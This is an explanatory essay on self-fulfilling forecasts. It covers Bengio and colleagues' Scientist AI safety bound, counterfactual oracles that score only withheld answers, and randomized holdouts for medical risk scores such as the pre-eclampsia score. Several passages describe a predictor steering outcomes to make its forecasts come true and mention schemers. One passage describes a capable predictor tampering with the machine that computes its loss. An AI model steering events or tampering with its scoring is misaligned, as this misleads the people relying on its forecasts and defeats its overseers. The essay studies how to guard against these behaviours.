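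The paper's main example is a random walk, in which a number z moves up or down by 1 at each step. The predictor publishes a probability that the next step is upward, and any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the true probability. A forecast outside that range sets the true probability to the nearer limit. Every forecast within the range is perfectly calibrated, so a predictor could steer z without losing accuracy.

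Nothing in this setup distinguishes up from down, so exchanging the two directions gives an equally likely world. An invariant predictor must therefore assign an upward step from z the same probability as a downward step from −z. This rules out steering z to +5 from everywhere, which would require forecasting a probability of 3/4 for an upward step at both +3 and −3. If the forecast is 3/4 at +3, invariance requires it to be 1/4 at −3.

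The mirror symmetry doesn't exclude steering toward zero, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. A predictor that forecasts 3/4 when z is below zero, 1/4 when z is above zero and 1/2 when z is at zero treats the two directions alike. In the long run, it keeps z within two steps of zero about 93 percent of the time. If every forecast were 1/2, z would typically be about ten steps from zero after 100 steps. The symmetry alone would also allow a predictor to steer toward +5 when z is positive and −5 when z is negative. If z started at +3, it would then reach +5 before zero about 97 percent of the time.

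More symmetry gives more protection. In a variant of the example, z moves around a circle, and a random shift after deployment makes every starting position equally likely, so an invariant predictor can't steer toward any particular position. Bank runs have much less symmetry. A 30 percent chance of a run can't simply be swapped with the 70 percent chance of no run, and the economy would look quite different after each outcome. Bengio and colleagues call the number of usable symmetries a critical caveat but don't analyze it.

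### The safety bound

Even if training never rewards steering, it might produce a harmful predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a guardrail, which uses the predictor's own estimates of harm to decide which forecasts to withhold. Designers choose a harmful event, and the guardrail blocks any forecast that it estimates would raise the odds of that event by too much. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would still raise those odds beyond a set limit. Such a predictor would have to underestimate the harm from its own forecasts. The central theorem is

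P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

If a vast number of randomly initialized predictors were grouped by training loss, which measures how far each is from the posterior, R_shell would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can raise the share of dangerous predictors in any group. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, at most one training run in a million would yield a dangerous predictor. If C_bad were instead a billion, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out.

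The proof takes only a few lines once one assumes that C_bad is finite. It doesn't show that either number is small, and Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can directly compute either in practice. Finding dangerous predictors could prove that R_shell is large, but a search that finds none wouldn't prove that it is small.

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In one illustration, the guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot and has to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If 1 percent of predictors make any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and mistakes with a common cause wouldn't be independent. If 1 percent of predictors generally underestimated the danger of emotional dependence, that one error could lead them to make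 all 10,000 misjudgments, and the share would then be close to 1 percent. Bengio and colleagues note a similar problem, that their estimate can fail if harmful errors barely affect the training loss.

C_bad is argued to be small because the signal in consequence-invariant training doesn't point toward dangerous predictors, so training could favor them only through an accidental correlation. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* criticizes similar reasoning with the opposite conclusion, that training will probably produce schemers (AIs that behave well in training in order to pursue a hidden goal later) because more kinds of schemer are possible. The essay points out that the same logic implies neural networks should always memorize their training data and never generalize. There are 2^100 ways to answer 100 new yes-or-no questions and only one is entirely correct, yet trained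 networks often get close to it. Training can therefore find extremely rare predictors when the training signal points toward them. Bengio and colleagues argue that it doesn't point toward dangerous ones, which is plausible but unproved.

The theorem also leaves open whether the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail, which Bengio and colleagues assume separately. Published criticism has mostly concerned earlier versions of their work, but some of it still applies. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that an earlier bound on harm assumed the candidates included an adequate model of the world, and that checking this would require the same assurance the bound was meant to provide. The July proposal still assumes that at least one candidate is correct. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that natural language, mathematics and computer code can together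 express any known scientific model. That makes the candidates more likely to include a good model, but a network with limited data might not find it.

LawZero's press release for the proposal, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. LawZero's explainer claims more than the theorem proves when it concludes that this training "does not produce a schemer".

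### The next training run

Bengio and colleagues explicitly allow a developer who later observes the predictor's effects to add them as ordinary records to a larger dataset and use it for a new training run. Their rule therefore protects only one run at a time. By the second run, the first predictor's effects are in the past, which the exchanges that define consequence-invariance do not change.

The developer could avoid the problem by never adding to the training data. A predictor with fixed parameters could still use new documents when answering a question, such as today's news that interest rates have risen. But, as with any date rule, it would have no training data on anything newer than the cut-off, so most developers would eventually want to retrain.

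Retraining on the larger dataset isn't necessarily naive updating. Suppose the newspaper prints a forecast of 0.3 for each of 1,000 similar banks, and 450 of them suffer runs. A naive update would put the risk for such banks at 0.45. The Scientist AI's dataset could also include the printed forecasts, so the predictor could attribute the additional runs to them. But suppose interest rates rose in the same month. Either the forecasts raised the risk from 0.3 to 0.45, or interest rates did and depositors ignored the newspaper. Both explanations predict 450 runs, so if the predictor gives them equal weight at the start, the data won't change those weights. Its estimate of the risk without a forecast is then 0.375, the average of 0.3 and 0.45. More cases of the same kind wouldn't help it distinguish the two explanations.

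A randomized holdout between training runs would help show whether the forecasts or interest rates caused the increase in bank runs. If the newspaper withheld its forecasts for 100 randomly chosen banks, about 30 of them should suffer runs if the forecasts caused the increase, and about 45 if interest rates did. A count of 30 would favor the forecast explanation by about 112 to 1 and lower the estimated risk of a run without a forecast to 0.301.

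A provenance rule that admitted only unexposed outcomes would keep those 100 banks and discard the other 900 labels. The estimated risk would be 0.30, with a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. The remaining data would not show what effect a published forecast has. But the estimate would be sound even if nobody had thought of the true explanation for the 450 runs, while the Bayesian calculation depends on having that explanation among its candidates.

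Both methods need a record of who received the forecasts, and the labels on claims and observations don't include one. A newspaper's forecast is public, but a large depositor might ask the predictor about a bank in private and then withdraw everything. If a run followed, the next dataset would include the run with no sign that a forecast had contributed to it.

Developers can also bring back selection for influence when they decide what to build next. Suppose they keep one predictor's design because its published forecasts scored well, and drop a rival design that scored worse. This repeats the choice of the checkpoint that forecasts 1.0 over the one that forecasts 0.6, but with years between choices instead of a month. Requirement 3.36 governs selection within a training run, so a separate rule would have to cover choices between runs. Developers could, for example, compare old predictors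 only on cases whose forecasts nobody saw, where forecasting 0.6 has the lower expected error.

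## Withholding a random share of forecasts

Forecasts that nobody read rarely come from a fair sample of cases, because somebody usually chose which ones to publish. A randomized holdout leaves that choice to chance. For the newspaper's forecasts of bank runs, it would work like this:

1. The predictor gives a probability of a run on a particular bank, and the operator stores the number where nobody can read or change it.
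2. A random draw that the predictor cannot foresee selects the forecast for withholding with probability ε, say 10 percent.
3. If the draw selects the forecast, the operator keeps it sealed. Otherwise, the newspaper prints it.
4. When the forecast period ends, someone who hasn't seen the sealed forecast records whether a run happened.
5. The operator opens the sealed forecast, scores it against that label and trains the predictor on the result. Printed forecasts and their outcomes never enter training.

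Sealing a forecast keeps depositors from reacting to it, and drawing the sealed forecasts at random keeps the sample representative. In the earlier example of 200 weak banks, half of them the subject of a rumor, the newspaper's choice of which banks to cover left a sample with a run rate of 14 percent instead of 30. If a random draw withholds 20 forecasts instead, about 10 will concern rumored banks and 10 the others. We would expect 5 runs in the first group and 1 in the second, for a total rate of 30 percent, even though nobody recorded the rumor.

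### Why the best forecast is the one that is accurate when unread

The same procedure also changes which forecast earns the best score. Let E be the event that the draw withholds the forecast. Suppose the predictor receives a proper score if E happens and a constant c if it doesn't. Then

expected reward = P(E) × (expected score given E) + (1 − P(E)) × c

The forecast can't affect the draw, so the last term is the same whatever the predictor answers. The first term is a fixed positive number times the expected score of an unread forecast. The answer that would score best if nobody read it therefore has the highest expected reward. Under a proper scoring rule, that answer is f, the probability of the event when no forecast is issued. The withholding rate changes how much expected reward differs between answers, but not which answer is best.

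In the running example, the probability of a run is 0.3 with no forecast and 0.3 + 0.5p after the newspaper prints p. When the newspaper printed and scored everything, the best-scoring forecast was 1.0. Suppose the draw withholds 10 percent of forecasts, and the predictor's penalty is its squared error on those and zero on the rest. The expected penalty is then 0.1 × 0.21 = 0.021 for a forecast of 0.3, 0.030 for 0.6, and 0.070 for 1.0. Because the predictor must answer without knowing the result of the draw, 0.3 is also its best answer for the forecasts that the newspaper later prints.

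*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proves a general version of this result. If an agent gets a constant reward whenever some event (here, publication) happens, and can't affect the event's probability, it behaves as if the event were impossible.

Their example is a robot that hands out drinking-age wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks. It gains 1 point for each person it serves who has a wristband. After the robot has decided who gets a wristband, humans check the age of a random 1 percent of customers, correct any mistakes and take away a point for each one. The robot does best by giving everyone a wristband, which earns about 0.99 points per customer, compared with about 0.50 for giving them only to people who look old enough. But if the robot's points count only for customers whom the humans check, its best policy is to give wristbands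 only to people who look old enough. It has to apply this policy to everyone, since it can't tell whom the humans will check.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event "unriggable" if the agent can't affect its probability, and the proof fails without this condition. Suppose the newspaper's editors overrule the draw whenever a forecast exceeds 0.9, because they consider such warnings too important to withhold. A forecast of 0.95 would then never be withheld, so it would never be scored. Its penalty would be zero, which is lower than the accurate forecast's penalty of 0.021.

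### What happens when a step goes wrong

If the predictor can see the result of the draw before it answers, it can give one forecast for sealed cases and another for printed ones. Only the sealed forecasts affect its reward, so training would still push those toward 0.3. Training would not constrain the printed forecasts that the newspaper's readers see, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

The draw can come before the forecast if its result stays hidden from the predictor. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes a version where someone flips a coin as soon as the question is submitted. Drawing afterwards is safer because no result exists to leak while the predictor is forecasting. Even a late draw is useless if it follows a pattern, such as withholding every tenth forecast, because the predictor could infer which of its answers will count.

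Breaking the seal early and scoring the printed forecasts are different mistakes, but both put forecasts that people have read among the scored ones. Let u be the share of scored forecasts that nobody read. In the running example, an unread forecast has an expected squared error of 0.3 − 0.6p + p², and a printed one has an expected squared error of 0.3 − 0.1p. The average over all scored forecasts is

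0.3 − (0.1 + 0.5u)p + up²

This is lowest at p = 0.25 + 0.05/u, capped at 1. Mixing also biases the labels. Runs happen in the scored cases at a rate of 0.3 + 0.5(1 − u)p, so by Hardt's formula, repeated retraining on those cases settles at 0.6/(1 + u).

| Share of scored forecasts that nobody read | Forecast with the best expected score | Forecast that retraining settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
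| 90% | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 0.57 |

If depositors learn one in ten of the sealed forecasts, the damage is small. Withholding 10 percent of forecasts achieves little if the operator then scores all of them, and in that case the best-scoring forecast is 0.75.

A low withholding rate makes the procedure more sensitive to mistakes. Suppose a clerk wrongly files 1 percent of the printed forecasts as withheld. With a withholding rate of 10 percent, the best-scoring forecast stays at about 0.30. With a rate of 0.1 percent, the misfiled forecasts outnumber the truly withheld ones by about ten to one, and the best-scoring forecast rises to about 0.80.

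The seal also has to last until someone records the label, which may be later than the event. If a bank limits withdrawals for two days and then recovers, it may be unclear whether that counts as a run, and a labeler who has seen a forecast of 0.9 might be more inclined to say that it does. The seal covers only the newspaper's own forecast, so another organization's published forecast could still affect the outcome.

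### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed this kind of withholding in 2017 as a safeguard for a possible future AI that only answers questions, which AI safety researchers call an oracle. An oracle rewarded for being right has the same reason to influence events as the newspaper's predictor, even though it seems safer than an AI that acts in the world. Their counterfactual oracle is rewarded only in episodes where nobody reads its answer. They call withholding an answer "erasure".

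In the procedure that *Understanding Agent Incentives* sets out, a biased coin chooses between two modes. In read mode, people read the answer and the system gets a reward of 0 whether or not it was right. In reward mode, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later compares it with the truth and gives a reward of 1 or −1. (For forecasts in the form of probabilities, a proper scoring rule would have to replace the 1 and −1.)

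The paper analyzes the procedure with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. In an ordinary question-answering system, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world and another from the state of the world to the reward, so the system can gain by changing the world through its answers. Read mode removes the arrow into the reward, so the system can still influence events but has no incentive to. Reward mode removes the arrow from the answer to the world, which leaves the incentive but takes away the ability.

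This argument requires the reward to be episodic, so that the reward for one question depends only on that question. Suppose a printed warning led the government to guarantee all deposits, after which runs almost never happened. Sealed forecasts in later years would be easy to get right. A predictor that maximized its total score over many years would gain from causing the guarantee, even though the printed warning received no reward. An episodic reward removes this gain because the later scores don't add to the reward for the warning. Whether training on such a reward produces a system that pursues only that reward is a separate question.

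Two later designs change where the erasure takes place. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses a diagram with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which nobody does. The reward depends only on the second copy, so the system gains nothing by influencing the first. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) confines erasure to the world model that the system uses for planning, and in reality people read every answer.

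That way, the newspaper's readers would get every forecast, but the system's estimate of f would depend entirely on its planning model. If the model wrongly leaves out the newspaper's effect on depositors, its estimate of the risk without a forecast will be too high, and no unaffected outcomes will be available to reveal the mistake. The Scientist AI's estimate of the risk with no prediction has the same weakness. Actually erasing forecasts means readers miss some of them, but it provides the outcomes needed to check the estimate.

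### Doing without a reward

The oracle's original design relies on a reward-maximizing agent. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, asked whether a plain sequence predictor could do the same job. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, concluded that it could. A sequence predictor receives a history h of past observations and predictions, and estimates the next observation o. In Armstrong's version, a special message e enters the history whenever an erasure happens. The predictor must always give its best prediction of o assuming that e comes next, even though it usually won't.

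The design works if, after an erasure, the outcome doesn't depend on which prediction the system made. For any two predictions p and p′,

P(o | h, e, p) = P(o | h, e, p′)

A leak would violate this equation, because depositors who learned of a sealed forecast of 0.9 would behave differently from those who learned of a forecast of 0.1.

Armstrong points out that a forecast that assumes erasure is easier to interpret, because it predicts what would happen if nobody saw it. An ordinary sequence predictor whose forecasts people read has to find one that stays correct after they react. That forecast is 0.6 in the running example, but in general finding it requires a good understanding of how people respond. Comparing the two kinds of forecast also indicates how much a forecast might influence events. If the newspaper withholds few forecasts, the system would answer 0.3 with the assumption and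 close to 0.6 without it.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) translates the idea into standard machine learning. "Erasure" then only means that a random draw has selected the current case for training. In the other cases, the operator can skip the training update instead of giving the predictor a constant reward. The rest is supervised learning, in which a program measures the distance between the forecast and the label and adjusts the predictor to reduce it. If the newspaper's predictor trains this way on sealed forecasts, its estimate approaches 0.3, the rate at which the outcome occurs in those cases.

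Dai adds that people may see the question while producing the label, as long as the predictor's answer stays isolated until the program computes the loss. Dai originally argued that self-confirming predictions couldn't happen during training if a secure program computed a simple distance. In a comment, Alex Turner objected that the program runs on a physical machine, which a sufficiently capable predictor might be able to tamper with. Dai replied that the risk seemed much smaller than when people produce the labels after seeing the output, but later reported a change of mind about the original claim.

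This version trains the predictor online, that is, while it is in use. Unlike a fixed dataset, a holdout of one forecast in ten keeps supplying outcomes unaffected by their forecasts as conditions change, for example after a new banking law. Dai warns that the predictor might perform very badly while it adjusts to such a change.

### Counterfactual oversight

Christiano had reached a similar procedure while working on a different problem, how to supervise a machine that makes too many decisions for people to review. Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a system that might buy assets or operate heavy machinery. Each time the system needs guidance, it consults a human at random, with a probability of perhaps 0.001 percent. Either way, it predicts what the human would say if consulted and acts on that prediction. A system making a million decisions a day would consult people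 about ten times, and they could spend hours on each answer.

The system must not be able to foresee the coin's result. If it can't, predicting what the human would say if consulted is the same as predicting what the human says when the coin comes up heads, and those cases provide training data. In the forecasting version, the system predicts the outcome of an event that nobody has been warned about, instead of the human's answer.

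Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a way to make training cases indistinguishable from the other cases a system handles. Machine-learning systems often fail because their training data differ from the cases they handle in use. A system trained on last year's loans, for example, may do badly on this year's. Counterfactual oversight draws the training cases at random from the cases in use, after the system has made its decision. If the system can't predict the draw, it can't behave differently in the cases chosen for training, so good behavior in training is evidence of good behavior elsewhere. Christiano considers this more than most present-day applications need, and would be surprised if researchers ever had to use a cryptographic random-number generator for it. He means the idea to show that supervised learning could in principle remain reliable with much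 more powerful systems.

For a forecaster, the guarantee covers only what happens up to publication. The cases that the newspaper prints resemble the sealed ones in all the information the predictor had when it answered, so its forecasts for both groups come from the same process. But publication then changes the outcomes. If the predictor answers 0.3 for every bank in the running example, runs follow 30 percent of the sealed forecasts and 45 percent of the printed ones. Random selection makes the sealed cases representative, and sealing the forecasts prevents them from affecting the outcomes. Counterfactual oversight depends mainly on random selection, while a counterfactual oracle needs both.

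### The same idea in hospitals

Liley and colleagues proposed holdouts for medical risk scores to remove the bias that naive updating causes. In each period between updates, the hospital doesn't calculate scores for some patients. Doctors treat these patients as if the score didn't exist, so their outcomes come from f, and a new model fitted to those outcomes estimates f without bias. In Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' version, the hospital withholds scores from a randomly chosen group of patients near the end of each period, fits the next score to their outcomes and uses it throughout the following period. In the pre-eclampsia example, these patients would get the usual care but no ASPRE score at their first scan.

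The logic is the same as for the oracle, but a regression only fits past outcomes, so the hospital has to worry about biased labels rather than about rewarding the model for influencing outcomes.

This is why a hospital can skip some of the oracle's precautions. It can make the draw before anyone calculates a score, and the doctors can know which patients are in the holdout, provided that this doesn't change how they treat them. The result of the draw is not an input to the regression, so it can't affect the scores. Nobody makes a forecast for the held-out patients, so there is also no sealed forecast that someone could open.

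If a hospital calculated scores for these patients but sealed them, it could use the outcomes to grade the current score as well as to fit the next one. It would need to grade on these patients if it replaced the regression with a system that could learn to exploit its own influence, because scoring that system on patients whose doctors had seen its forecasts would again reward it for making outcomes more predictable.

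Liley and colleagues note that a randomly selected holdout would also resemble a clinical trial, because comparing patients with and without scores shows what effect the scores have. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose a more drastic experiment to detect such effects before anyone trains a model. They assign every case a prediction of yes or no by tossing a fair coin, then test whether the outcomes of the two groups differ.

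If α₀ and α₁ are the probabilities of the event after a prediction of no and of yes, they estimate the minimum number of cases in each group as

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

where 3.841 is the threshold of a chi-squared test at the 5 percent level. In the running example, printing 0 gives a 30 percent chance of a run and printing 1 gives an 80 percent chance, so the formula requires only 8 banks in each group. If printing 1 raised the chance only to 32 percent, it would require about 4,100. Even then, the test would detect the influence only about half the time, because at that size the expected difference only just reaches the threshold.

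The simple form of the test also assumes that predictions have the same effect on every kind of case. If a warning made runs more likely at weak banks and less likely at sound ones, the two effects could cancel out and the test would detect no effect. The experiment also gives people predictions unrelated to their case, whereas a holdout gives them none.

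## How many forecasts to withhold

If a predictor makes N forecasts and the operator withholds each with probability ε, about εN will yield unaffected outcomes. For 10,000 forecasts about similar banks, withholding 1 percent gives about 100 labels, and withholding 10 percent gives about 1,000. An estimate of the probability f from n independent labels has a standard error of √(f(1 − f)/n). When f is 0.3, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points with 100 labels and 1.4 with 1,000, so withholding ten times as many forecasts reduces it only by a factor of about three.

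Whether a standard error of 4.6 points is small enough depends on the size of the bias the labels have to correct. In the running example, naive updating settles at 0.6 instead of 0.3, and 100 clean labels would easily reveal that 30-point gap. With the weaker influence of 0.3 + 0.2p, it settles at 0.375, a gap of 7.5 points. That is only 1.6 times the standard error with 100 labels, so sampling error could hide it, but five times the standard error with 1,000.

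These figures also hold only if all 10,000 banks are alike. If the predictor has to distinguish 20 equally common kinds of bank, withholding 10 percent of forecasts leaves only 50 labels for each kind, with a standard error of 6.5 points. A model trained on all the kinds together can do better, but only to the extent that they resemble one another.

Rare events need many more labels. If the chance of a run is 1 percent, 100 withheld forecasts will include one run on average, but there is a 37 percent chance they will include none. With 100 labels and f at 0.3, the standard error is about 15 percent of f. Matching that relative accuracy at f = 0.01 takes about 4,200 labels, or 42 percent of the 10,000 forecasts. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) describes a model with 21 parameters that predicts catheter-related bloodstream infections. It needs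 at least 7,027 catheter episodes if 3.14 percent of them lead to infection, and 16,621 if 1.31 percent do. Both samples would contain about 220 infections.

Slow resolution adds an error that withholding more forecasts can't reduce. Suppose the newspaper makes its 10,000 forecasts evenly over one year, and each covers the following 12 months. The last forecast resolves at the end of the second year, when the average forecast is 18 months old. If the risk has been rising by 2 percentage points a year, estimates based on the labels will be 3 points too low.

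### What one more withheld forecast costs and gains

A higher withholding rate gives a better predictor to fewer people. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues turn this trade-off into a formula. Suppose N patients pass through a hospital between one update of a risk score and the next. The hospital withholds scores from n of them and trains the next score on their outcomes. The total cost is

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

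where k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score was trained on n withheld cases. The cost can be the number of people who fall ill, or it can include the expense of treating them. The first term covers the current holdout, and the second covers the patients who get the new score in the next period. For simplicity, the formula assumes that both periods have holdouts of the same size.

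Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that ℓ has a single lowest point under four assumptions:

- The cost for a patient without a score doesn't depend on how many others go without one.
- More training cases always make the score more useful.
- Each additional case helps less than the one before.
- A score trained on very few cases is worse than no score, but one trained on enough cases is better.

At the lowest point, k₁ − k₂(n) equals (N − n) times the rate at which k₂ is falling. The difference is what one more patient loses by going without a score, and the product is what the patients who get scores gain in total from the extra label. That gain grows with the number of people who will use the predictor, so a larger population justifies a larger holdout.

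The size of the holdout grows much more slowly than the population, however. Measure each cost as the loss compared with a perfect score, and suppose that the loss from an imperfect score is C/n. This follows if the loss is proportional to the score's squared error and that error falls as 1/n, which is typical of linear models. The total is then k₁n + C(N − n)/n, and the best size is

n* = √(CN/k₁)

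The table shows an invented case in which a forecast from a perfect predictor is worth 1 unit and C is 25. A predictor trained on 25 labels is then no better than having no forecast, and one trained on 100 labels loses a quarter of the possible value.

| Forecasts (N) | Best number to withhold | Share withheld | Share of possible value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 158 | 16% | 29% |
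| 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.5% | 1% |

A large forecasting service can withhold a tiny share of its forecasts and still learn well, but a small one loses much of its value whatever share it withholds.

The same square root appears in the design of clinical trials, where patients in the trial may get the worse treatment so that later patients can get the better one. *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* (Stallard, Miller and colleagues, 2016) extends an earlier proof of the square-root rule to many kinds of outcome. In one example, 100 patients could receive either a standard treatment that works half the time or a new one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The best trial gives the new treatment to 9 patients, close to the 10 calculated from the large-population formula.

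A planner can rule out very large trials even with no information about how much the treatments differ. Kawato and Sakaguchi (2026), in *How Much to Experiment?*, consider a trial that splits its participants equally between two treatments, after which everyone else gets the one that did better. Under a normal approximation, testing more than a third of the population is never best. If the treatment depends on each person's characteristics and the estimates improve only with the fourth root of the sample size, the limit falls to a fifth. These limits don't apply directly to holdouts, because half the people in such a trial get the better treatment, whereas everyone in a holdout goes without a forecast.

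### Updating more often

The square-root rule covers a single update, but a score also becomes outdated between updates as the population changes. If the hospital updates on a fixed schedule, it has three sources of loss: patients without scores, errors from training on a limited sample, and drift. A holdout of about √N balances the first two, but the loss from drift stays proportional to N, because every patient gets a slightly outdated score no matter how many labels were used in training.

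A hospital with more patients can reduce this loss by updating more often. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues show that if the number of updates and the number of patients whose scores are withheld for each update both grow as N^(1/3), the total loss from withholding, drift and sampling error grows only as N^(2/3). A hospital with 1,000 times as many patients would update 10 times as often and withhold scores from 10 times as many patients each time, or 100 times as many scores in total. The losses from drift and sampling error would also rise by a factor of 100, because 1,000 times as many patients would each lose a tenth as much.

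The total loss from never updating, or from naive updating, grows at least in proportion to N. A score that nobody updates goes out of date for every patient, however many there are. The argument about naive updating compares two consecutive periods. If the first period's score is inaccurate, patients suffer then. If it is accurate, doctors use it to prevent many cases, which makes the next score wrong. Averaged over the two periods, the loss per patient doesn't shrink as the population grows. The same argument works without drift, when the hospital would do best to leave its score alone.

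When updates follow a fixed schedule, every approach has a cost proportional to N, but the holdout approach's cost is a smaller multiple of N. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues compare the holdout approach with an imaginary hospital that can see what would have happened without a score, so it never has to withhold one. If updates are frequent enough, the cost of the holdout approach comes arbitrarily close to that hospital's as N grows, while the costs of the other approaches stay higher by some factor. In their simulation, which updated the score every ten time steps, the cost of naive updating rose sharply after updates, while the cost of the holdout approach stayed low except for a brief spike each time the hospital withheld scores.

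### Why influenced outcomes can't replace the holdout

These comparisons would be unfair if a clever analyst could work out f from patients who did get scores. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues show why that generally fails, even for an analyst who knows exactly how useful accurate scores are. Under their assumptions, the influenced outcomes give only one equation:

k₂ × (mean squared gap between the score and f) = k₁ − (average reduction in risk due to the score)

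Here k₁ is the reduction that a perfect score would achieve, and k₂ is a constant that converts squared error into lost benefit. One equation about averages can't determine the risk for every kind of patient.

For example, suppose a hospital gives two equally large groups of patients a score of 30 percent, and 15 percent of each group then falls ill. Without the score, the risk might have been 20 percent in the first group and 40 percent in the second, or the reverse. In both cases, the score was off by 10 points for everyone and reduced the average risk from 30 to 15 percent. The equation holds in both cases, but the group that needs more help is different in each.

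Knowing the old f would be enough only if the analyst also knew exactly how it had changed since, and then the hospital could adjust the score without new data. Hardt's method avoids this problem only by assuming that the influence is steady and linear. Other methods combine influenced labels with labels from cases where the forecast was withheld, but they need their own assumptions.

### The pre-eclampsia score

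Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply their method to the ASPRE score. They imagine a region of 5 million people with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new version of the score every five years, so N is 400,000. Doctors give aspirin to the 10 percent of patients who appear to be at highest risk, and the researchers assume that aspirin cuts those patients' risk by 63 percent. Without a score, doctors would follow existing guidelines, and the 10 percent they chose would include only about 20 percent of the patients who would develop pre-eclampsia. The risk for a patient without a score, k₁, is therefore 2.354 percent.

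To estimate k₂(n), they needed a learning curve, which shows how a score improves with more training cases. They didn't have the original patient records, so they simulated patients with similar characteristics and treated a rescaled version of ASPRE as each patient's true risk. Then they trained models on samples of different sizes, measured how well each model picked out high-risk patients, and fitted a curve of the form an^(−b) + c to the results.

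The best holdout came to 12,684 pregnancies, or 3.2 percent of the total, with a 90 percent interval from 10,811 to 14,556. A second method, which allows the curve to depart from that form, gave 13,313. With 12,684 in the holdout, the risk for patients who get the next score is 2.034 percent, and the region should expect 8,177 cases over five years. The extra cases in the holdout are

12,684 × (2.354% − 2.034%) ≈ 41

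or about 299 cases instead of 258. That is roughly one extra case for every 310 patients who go without a score.

The exact size of the holdout matters surprisingly little. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2025), in *ASPRE example*, repeat the calculation and get a slightly different curve, k₂(n) = 0.347n^(−0.889) + 0.02025, with an optimum of 10,271. Applying that curve to other holdout sizes gives these totals:

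| Holdout size | Share of pregnancies | Expected cases over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1% | 8,657 |
| 2,000 | 0.5% | 8,269 |
| 5,000 | 1.3% | 8,189 |
| 10,271 | 2.6% | 8,172 |
| 20,000 | 5% | 8,187 |
| 40,000 | 10% | 8,243 |

Halving or doubling the best holdout size adds fewer than 20 cases. A holdout of 500 adds nearly 500 cases, because everyone in the next five years gets an inaccurate score, while a holdout of 40,000 adds only about 70. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues therefore recommend erring toward a larger holdout.

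The figure of 41 extra cases is less certain than the optimum's narrow interval suggests. The two risks used to calculate it come from different groups of patients: k₁ is based on a study in which 2.7 percent developed pre-eclampsia, while k₂ is based on an assumed rate of 2.4 percent without treatment. If k₁ were also based on 2.4 percent, the same formula would put it at about 2.11 percent, and the holdout would have about 10 extra cases instead of 41. Withholding a score would then do less harm, so the best holdout on the second curve would double to about 20,700. The learning curve may also be optimistic. In the synthetic data, a simple logistic regression did almost as well as the formula that had generated the risks, and real patients are unlikely to be so easy to model.

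To limit drift, the researchers advise holding out patients late in the five years. At 80,000 pregnancies a year, a holdout of 12,684 would take about two months to fill even if every score were withheld. Outcomes then take months to arrive, because doctors calculate the score early in pregnancy and pre-eclampsia usually develops in the last third. So the holdout would have to end roughly half a year before the new score is due.

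### Forecasts of world events

Most forecasts of bank runs, elections or wars fit this model less well. One problem is deciding what k₁ should measure. A pre-eclampsia score prevents illness, so patients are worse off without it. But in the running example, publishing an accurate forecast of 0.3 raises the chance of a run to 0.45. If the only harm counted is runs, withholding forecasts reduces it, and the best holdout includes every bank. The newspaper would also have to value the benefit to readers, such as depositors who save their money because of a warning, and there is no established way to measure that.

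There may also be too few questions. A forecaster of sovereign defaults might face 40 questions a year. Withholding 10 percent of the forecasts would give four labels, with a standard error of 23 percentage points if f is 0.3. Reducing that to 4.6 points would take 100 labels, or two and a half years of withholding every forecast. With so few cases, the best number to withhold also depends heavily on guesses about what the experiment will find. For a population of 500, Kawato and Sakaguchi calculate that the trial size that minimizes the worst possible loss is 100 if two treatments can differ by at most 1 unit, and 24 if they can differ by as much as 10.

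Correlated outcomes can be a problem even when questions are plentiful. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assume that held-out patients' outcomes are independent, which is reasonable because one patient's pre-eclampsia reveals little about another's. But a rise in interest rates can endanger many banks at once. If the outcomes for any two banks have a correlation of r, the variance of an estimate from n labels is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be if the outcomes were independent. With r at 0.05, the standard error is 11.2 points with 100 labels and 10.3 with 1,000. Adding more labels cannot bring it below 10.2, because they all come from the same economic conditions.

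The remedy is to spread the holdout over time. If the newspaper collected 100 labels in each of ten months, and conditions in those months were unrelated, the standard error would fall to about 3.5 points. This conflicts with the advice to hold out pregnancies late in the period, because spreading the holdout produces older labels. However, concentrating it risks learning from an unusual month.

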